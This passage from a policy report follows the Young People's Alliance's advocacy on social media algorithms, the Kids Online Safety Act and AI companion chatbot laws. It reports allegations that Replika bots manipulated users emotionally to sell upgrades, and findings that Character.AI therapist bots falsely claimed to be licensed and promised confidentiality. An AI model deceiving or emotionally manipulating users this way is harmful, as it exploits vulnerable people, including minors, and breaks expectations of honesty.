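The committee approved the bill that same day and sent it to the Appropriations Committee because it would have spent $100,000 on a registry of platforms' privacy policies. Open States' *Social Media Algorithmic Control in Information Technology Act* (2023) lists no floor vote or other action after that. It lists 62 sponsors, a majority of the 120-member House, but legislators risk little by signing on to a bill, and the chamber's leaders decide what comes to a vote. Nobody has publicly explained why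 this one stalled.

Hiner had hoped other states would copy the idea, and North Carolina returned to it. On June 17, 2025, a House committee unanimously approved House Bill 860, the "Social Media Control in IT Act," according to Carolina Journal's *NC advances youth privacy bill targeting social media*. That bill would also bar large platforms from using minors' data for advertising or tailored algorithms, and require platforms to get users' consent before using their personal data in recommendations. It is unclear whether YPA worked on it.

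### The Kids Online Safety Act

YPA has claimed credit for getting provisions on algorithms into the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. YPA probably did not originate those provisions. The bill's transparency rules for algorithms came from the separate Filter Bubble Transparency Act, according to IAPP's *Kids Online Safety Act could pass and it applies to you*. Senators introduced that act in 2019, before YPA existed. The first version of the Kids Online Safety Act, from February 2022, already let minors opt out of personalized recommendations.

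YPA did not support the bill at first. Ava Smithing, its advocacy director, explained why in a July 2024 PBS interview (Sy, Norris and Merchant, *Bill aimed at protecting children online sparks debate over censorship and privacy*). YPA had shared the fears of critics such as Dara Adkison, the head of TransOhio, who worried that officials would use the bill to restrict websites serving transgender people. YPA endorsed the bill after a February 2024 revision limited state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care and tied that duty to platforms' design features.

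Smithing did not say in the interview that YPA caused those changes. YPA may have helped, along with the many other groups that wanted them, but helping with the 2024 revisions would be a smaller achievement than adding the rules on algorithms.

Smithing also said that she downloaded Instagram at 11 or 12, and that its algorithm led her from bikini advertisements to posts about dieting and then eating disorders. She said that under the bill she would have seen only what she had searched for. This overstates the bill's effect, because it would have let minors opt out of personalized recommendations but not required them to.

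India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a different objection, that platforms would have to collect more information to identify minors and that thieves could steal it. Smithing replied that the bill did not change the existing legal standard for knowing a user's age, and that companies already collect enough data to target advertising. This answers only part of the objection, because a company that faces penalties for mistreating minors has a new reason to check everyone's age.

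The Senate passed the bill 91–3 on July 30, 2024, but the House never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, and a House subcommittee advanced a new version on December 11 (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*). The House's broader KIDS Act incorporated it along with rules on AI chatbots, and that package advanced in committee in March 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Kids Online Safety Act*. Neither bill appears to have become law.

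In *How the KOSA and KIDS Acts will Harm Vulnerable Teenagers*, the National Youth Rights Association, another youth advocacy group, objects that the KIDS Act would let parents approve or block the people who message their teenagers. It argues that this could make it harder for teenagers to seek help privately.

YPA also worked on technology through the courts. In its 2024 return on Siviq, the Education Fund reported filing a brief in a "prominent technology lawsuit" and giving expert testimony in ongoing litigation, but it did not name any case. Separately, Smithing appeared before a House subcommittee in April 2024 at a hearing on children's online safety and data privacy.

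### The Replika complaint

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. It keeps people online by seeming to care about them, whereas a recommendation algorithm does so by choosing other people's posts for them. YPA treats both as manipulative design. The Education Fund listed both in its 2024 return as subjects of one research program.

YPA's first major action on AI companions came on January 28, 2025. Together with Encode, another youth advocacy group, and the Tech Justice Law Project, it asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika, an app that offers AI friends and romantic partners to millions of users. The three groups accused Replika's owner, Luka, of deceptive and unfair business practices. Because they filed the complaint so early in the year, they probably did some of the work in 2024, which fits the subjects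 listed in the return.

Part of the complaint concerned advertising. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* gives the groups' main allegations:

- Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence.
- It made unsupported claims that the app could teach languages and improve users' finances.
- It misstated scientific research.
- It invented testimonials and attached real people's social media handles to them.

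The complaint also concerned Replika's design. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that the groups alleged a Replika bot would send a blurred "romantic" image that, when clicked, opened an offer to buy the premium version. Bots also allegedly promoted upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments. The groups argued that Luka made its bots as human-like as possible so that users would become emotionally dependent on them.

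The allegations about advertising are easier to test because the FTC can compare an ad with the study it cites and check whether the person in a testimonial exists. Evidence of emotional harm is less conclusive. Chow describes a 2023 study in which Replika bots tried to speed up relationships by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. Hiner calls this "love-bombing." Other research linked the app to addiction and social anxiety, though some studies found that it could support people. Anxious or lonely people may be more likely to use a companion in the first place, so such a link does not establish that the app worsened their anxiety or loneliness.

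Replika is officially for adults, but Hiner said many teenagers get around its safeguards. The company did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered earlier criticism in 2024 by saying that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat and that the technology had become much better.

The FTC does not appear to have taken public action against Luka since. Its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in September 2024 that regulators should not create "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses." But in September 2025 the FTC under him ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots' effects on children. Luka was not among them. The FTC had come to share YPA's concern, but there is no sign that the complaint caused this. By then, parents had sued Character.AI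 over the deaths of teenagers.

### Joint complaints and model laws

YPA next mostly signed on to other groups' work. In June 2025, it and 20 other organizations joined the Consumer Federation of America in a complaint about chatbots posing as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They sent it to the FTC and to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards across the country.

YPA signed the Consumer Federation of America's complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), which documents false claims by therapist chatbots on Character.AI. Investigators created a "trauma therapist" and specified that it was unlicensed, but it told a user that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a license number. Another therapist character, with more than 46 million interactions, promised confidentiality even though Character.AI's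 privacy policy let the company use the conversations. The tests did not measure how many users believed these claims.

A month earlier, representatives of more than 50 organizations had signed a National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety. According to *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids* (Lucas, 2025), the declaration opposed AI for minors that is designed to profit from longer use, and classed human-like companions as a form of manipulation. Its other principles covered data collection, parental control, harmful content and outside audits. Lucas names only some of the signers, and YPA is not among them.

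In January 2026, YPA endorsed the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law for states to adopt. The bill would make chatbot companies liable for injuries their products cause, even if they had taken all reasonable care. Companies could not use chats to target advertising or train models on minors' conversations, and they would have to remind users every hour that they were talking to a chatbot. Like House Bill 644, the bill would restrict the use of personal data to shape what a chatbot tells someone. But it would protect adults as well as children and would not prohibit minors from using companions.

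### The Human-Like Artificial Intelligence Coalition

YPA went further with its Human-Like Artificial Intelligence Coalition. In November 2025, ten groups proposed that only adults should have access to chatbots that form relationships with users or otherwise behave like humans. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) does not use the coalition's name, but the members and subject make it almost certain that this is the same alliance. Besides YPA, it included:

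- the consumer groups Public Citizen and Consumer Federation of America
- the children's groups Common Sense Media and Fairplay
- the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's group, The Anxious Generation
- American Compass, Family Policy Alliance, All Girls Allowed and the Institute for Families and Technology.

American Compass and Family Policy Alliance are conservative, which makes this a better example of YPA's bipartisanship than its list of funders.

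The proposal defined human-like features as behavior that could lead someone to believe an AI has "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires." Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to verify users' ages. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the rules, and individuals could sue. Therapeutic chatbots might be exempt if regulators treated them like medical devices or a doctor supervised their use. Hiner told Axios that AI companions are a "crutch" that can temporarily relieve children's loneliness but weakens their ability to connect with other people.

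The think tank ITIF opposes this approach. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* accepts that companions may encourage unhealthy attachment and overuse, especially among children. But it argues that they can tutor students without judging them and offer support when friends or family are unavailable. It says a ban would remove those benefits, and some children would get around it with their parents' information or with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. ITIF prefers clear disclosures and limits on gambling-like rewards.

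ITIF also criticizes vague legal duties, such as the "duty of loyalty" to users in a 2025 North Carolina bill. It expects that companies will restrict their products too much if they are unsure what such a duty requires. Chow reported that groups such as YPA wanted Congress to consider a similar duty, a fiduciary relationship that would require platforms to act in their users' interests.

Age checks are a bigger problem for the coalition than they were for House Bill 644, which only required platforms to ask users their age. To keep minors away from human-like chatbots, companies would need a way to tell which users are adults. Aundrea Gomez's op-ed for AFA Action also objects to YPA's technology proposals on privacy grounds. The coalition's call for "reasonable" methods only partly answers this objection, because how much privacy users lose depends on which methods regulators accept.

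UNC-Chapel Hill credits the coalition's work with the introduction of bills in several states. That is plausible, but some bills predate that work. California's governor had already vetoed one in 2025, and Minnesota legislators had introduced another. Individual members of the coalition also promoted their own versions. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* uses nearly the same definition of human-like features as the coalition, so a bill with that wording could be based on either.

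No public list of the coalition's bills exists. The nearest substitute is Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, which tracks state bills and groups them by how strongly they protect minors. As of June 23, 2026, it listed 24 bills that would protect minors from manipulative features, the category closest to the coalition's aims. Fourteen had failed, only Washington's had become law, and New York's had passed both chambers. Eight states had enacted bills in a weaker category, which Public Citizen describes as protecting minors from "extreme harms."

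Public Citizen belongs to the coalition and has its own model to promote, so its ratings are not neutral. The laws it rates as weaker may also contain more of what YPA wants than those ratings suggest. Eichen and Leong (2026) found in *Chatbot laws* that the chatbot laws passed in 11 states had much in common, including limits on some manipulative engagement and human-like behavior toward minors.

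### Hawaii and the "status quo"

By March 2026, Hiner was more worried about weak laws than about having none. Legislators in six states, including Hawaii, had introduced bills similar to one that Oregon had just passed, but with new exceptions for AI companies. Hiner told Transformer for its article *Six states, one playbook* that such laws "would be cementing the status quo," and that legislators would believe they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected.

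Transformer identified three main differences between the six bills and Oregon's law. Five of the six exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could exclude products from Google and Meta. The bills limited victims' ability to sue, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's SB 3001 required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty."

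Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, disagreed with Hiner that Hawaii's wording was too lenient. It argued that the rules could push companies to verify users' ages or collect more data on their behavior. NetChoice (2026), another industry group, opposed SB 3001 altogether because of its privacy mandates, vague standards and penalties.

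Hiner was supporting an alternative in Hawaii, probably HB 1782. In *HB1782 SD2* (2026), the Hawaii State Legislature expressed concern about AI that simulates companionship and uses "emotional reinforcement" to keep minors engaged. Lawmakers later combined the bill with SB 3001. According to Hawaii House Democrats, the final version included protections against manipulative engagement techniques, though Public Citizen still placed it in the weaker category. The bill passed both chambers and was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

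Hawaii's lawmakers connected social media to AI, as YPA had been doing. In the findings of *SB3001 CD1* (2026), they cited a New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta and evidence that the company had made its platforms addictive for young people.

The other five bills did better than Hiner would have liked. Colorado, Georgia and Idaho enacted theirs, and Nebraska folded its bill into another that became law. Arizona's passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it.

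YPA has also defended states' right to pass their own AI laws. In 2025, YPA, Encode, Fairplay and Common Sense Media were the first four signers of a letter opposing a proposed federal moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. They argued that the past decade of social media had shown the harm of waiting. That July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Opposition to it extended far beyond these groups. In August 2026, YPA and other groups endorsed the federal Youth AI Privacy Act, partly because it would let states keep stronger protections, according to EPIC.

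### Jobs, housing and the American dream

YPA kept its economic agenda when it took up AI, as the name of Hiner's planned campaign, the "Declaration for the American Dream," suggests. On its membership form, the group argues that neither party is prioritizing opportunity, affordability or community, the three areas it expects AI to make worse.

The argument about community is the most developed. YPA believes that companions will deepen young people's loneliness, and it has proposed specific restrictions on them. Its position on work is much less detailed: it warns that AI could reduce economic opportunity, but does not appear to have endorsed a bill on AI and employment. Such a bill could address retraining, layoffs or entry-level hiring, and for any of these YPA would need different allies from those who want to keep children away from chatbots. It is also unclear whether the campaign has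 begun, or which housing and jobs policies it will support.
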